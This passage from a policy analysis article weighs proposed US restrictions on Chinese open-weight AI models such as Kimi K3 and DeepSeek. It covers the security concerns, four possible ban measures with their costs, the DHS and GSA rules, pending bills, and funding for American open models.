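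The security harms are more varied, and most don't depend on distillation. Sending prompts to Moonshot's servers exposes them to Chinese law. A company that runs K3 on its own computers avoids that risk, but the model could still write insecure code. Just Security cites a test by the security firm CrowdStrike in which politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek R1 up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe vulnerabilities. Criminals can also misuse K3, whose safeguards are weak. Distillation adds to these risks only to the extent that Claude's answers made K3 more capable.

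Another worry is that China could gain influence over other countries' technology if they build their software around Kimi and Qwen. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that a company that publishes its model benefits from "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself". This worry is a reason to compete with Chinese models whether or not their makers copied anyone, and a ban inside the United States would do little to address it.

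The third premise depends on whom Washington wants to stop, because a ban would work best against the users who pose the least danger. No one can recall K3 from computers that already hold a copy, and people abroad can keep sharing it. A criminal would ignore an American ban, and a rival laboratory in Beijing wouldn't be subject to it. But a ban could still reduce K3's commercial use. Banks, hospitals and listed companies mostly obey the law, and their lawyers would probably tell them to drop K3 even if inspectors could never find it.

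It would help American developers only if those users then bought from them. Doshi's prediction suggests that closed laboratories would gain some business, and Axios judged powerful American open alternatives "limited at best". A start-up that reaches a Chinese model through an API might switch fairly cheaply, for example from DeepSeek V4-Pro to the similarly priced GPT-5.4 mini. Switching would be harder for a company that had retrained a Chinese model on its own data, because it couldn't download GPT-5.4 mini's parameters. It would have to repeat the work on an American open model, possibly a weaker one.

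### Four possible measures

People used "ban" to describe measures with very different effects. The last column shows how each would affect an American company already running K3 on its own servers.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Effect on the company running K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | Federal agencies and their suppliers | It can carry on, but may be unable to sell products containing K3 to the government |
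| Limits on cloud hosting | Companies that run models for others | It can probably carry on, unless the rule counts a company's own servers as hosting |
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Suppliers of controlled American goods and technology | It can carry on, but may need a licence to share controlled technology with Moonshot |
| General ban on use | Every user in the United States | It must stop using K3, unless the government exempts existing copies |

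Few small companies could afford to run K3 themselves. Its parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed version would need at least five chips and in practice a standard server with eight. At November's rental price of $7.19 an hour per chip, that server would cost about $500,000 a year. Most start-ups would probably pay a hosting company by the token instead, so limits on hosting would affect them almost as much as a general ban.

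Axios wrote that adding the laboratories to the Entity List would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That seems too strong, because Just Security reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Z.AI, which is already on the list. A listing could still scare off cautious customers.

A general ban would face legal and practical problems. If the president relied on IEEPA, users could argue that published parameters fall under the law's exemption for "informational materials". The Commerce Department could instead use its supply-chain powers, as it did in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It banned Kaspersky's sales and updates in the United States but didn't penalise people who kept using the software. A similar rule for K3 would let the company in the table keep using it but make it hard for new customers to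 start.

### What was in force by December

The federal government had adopted only the narrowest of these measures. On 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order barring federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requiring them to remove any they already had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems, and states including Texas, New York and Virginia had imposed their own limits, according to LexBlog.

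DHS had kept the order from the public for months. Bot Mutiny says the text gives 24 July as its original release date, while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates it to 26 June. Counting from either date, the 60 days agencies had to request an exception ended before the public could read the order.

DHS based the order on the risk that prompts and personal data would reach China, and on possible malware and security flaws, not on distillation. The order couldn't have cited the September advisory, which came out later. DHS named only DeepSeek, so the order doesn't stop an agency from using Kimi K3, the model Kratsios had most specifically called a copy. China's commerce ministry nevertheless called the order a typical case of "overstretching the concept of national security", as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*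 (2026) reported.

Udinmwen (2026) explained in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. Agencies may struggle to find it inside other companies' software, and contractors may be unsure what the order requires of them. After an earlier order under the same law, against the software company Acronis AG, the National Law Review wrote that contractors were "left to speculate" about what counted as prohibited use.

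The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, adopted a broader contract clause on 19 October. The first draft required contractors to use only American AI, and a June revision asked them to "maximize" their use of it (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). The final version doesn't require contractors to pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of "fully open" models. A model counts as fully open only if its developer publishes the training code and data as well as the parameters (Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

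Will (2026) noted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that models whose developers publish only the parameters don't qualify for that exemption. Most leading Chinese open models are of this kind. So is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, though it should satisfy a rule about foreign control because OpenAI is American. The clause generally doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. A company could therefore use K3 to help write its own accounting software and still sell the government an unrelated chatbot.

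Congress was considering wider bans. Zhou describes the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced on 1 October, which would bar the government from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. The Senate committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon exclude models from ten named Chinese companies. Only five of the ten are among the six that the September advisory accused of distillation. Zhou's list of the ten also includes Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and 01.ai, but not StepFun, the sixth company accused. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

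The Senate provision would also exclude "derivative" models, including those distilled from a restricted model. Depending on what "substantially derived" means, that could include the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which was trained partly on output from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. GSA's clause, by contrast, would probably treat Olmo 3 favourably as a fully open model. Officials trying to promote American open models could therefore bar one of the most transparent of them from the Pentagon.

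Washington also punished some Chinese companies for stealing AI secrets by means other than distillation. On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned five companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing trade secrets (*Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report). John Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule on overseas chips would help to protect America's lead. The rule affects what Chinese developers can train next, but it doesn't stop an American company from running K3.

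### Paying for American alternatives

Some supporters of open models wanted the US government to compete with Chinese developers instead of blocking them. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia had already committed about $152 million to help the Allen Institute build open models for science, but a single training run for a frontier model can cost far more.

Most of the larger investments are private. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Zhou reports that Nvidia was considering investing more or hiring the start-up's core team. Beam has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as K3, and uses 23 billion of them at a time, so it should be much cheaper to run. Reflection designed it for programming and carrying out tasks, for which many start-ups had turned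 to Chinese models.

Nvidia can afford to give models away because they increase demand for its chips. Reflection, like Moonshot, has to find another way to make money from a model that anyone can run for free. If Nvidia hired Reflection's team, it would be paying for one of the main American alternatives to K3, and that model's future would depend on whether Nvidia still thought free models helped sell its chips.
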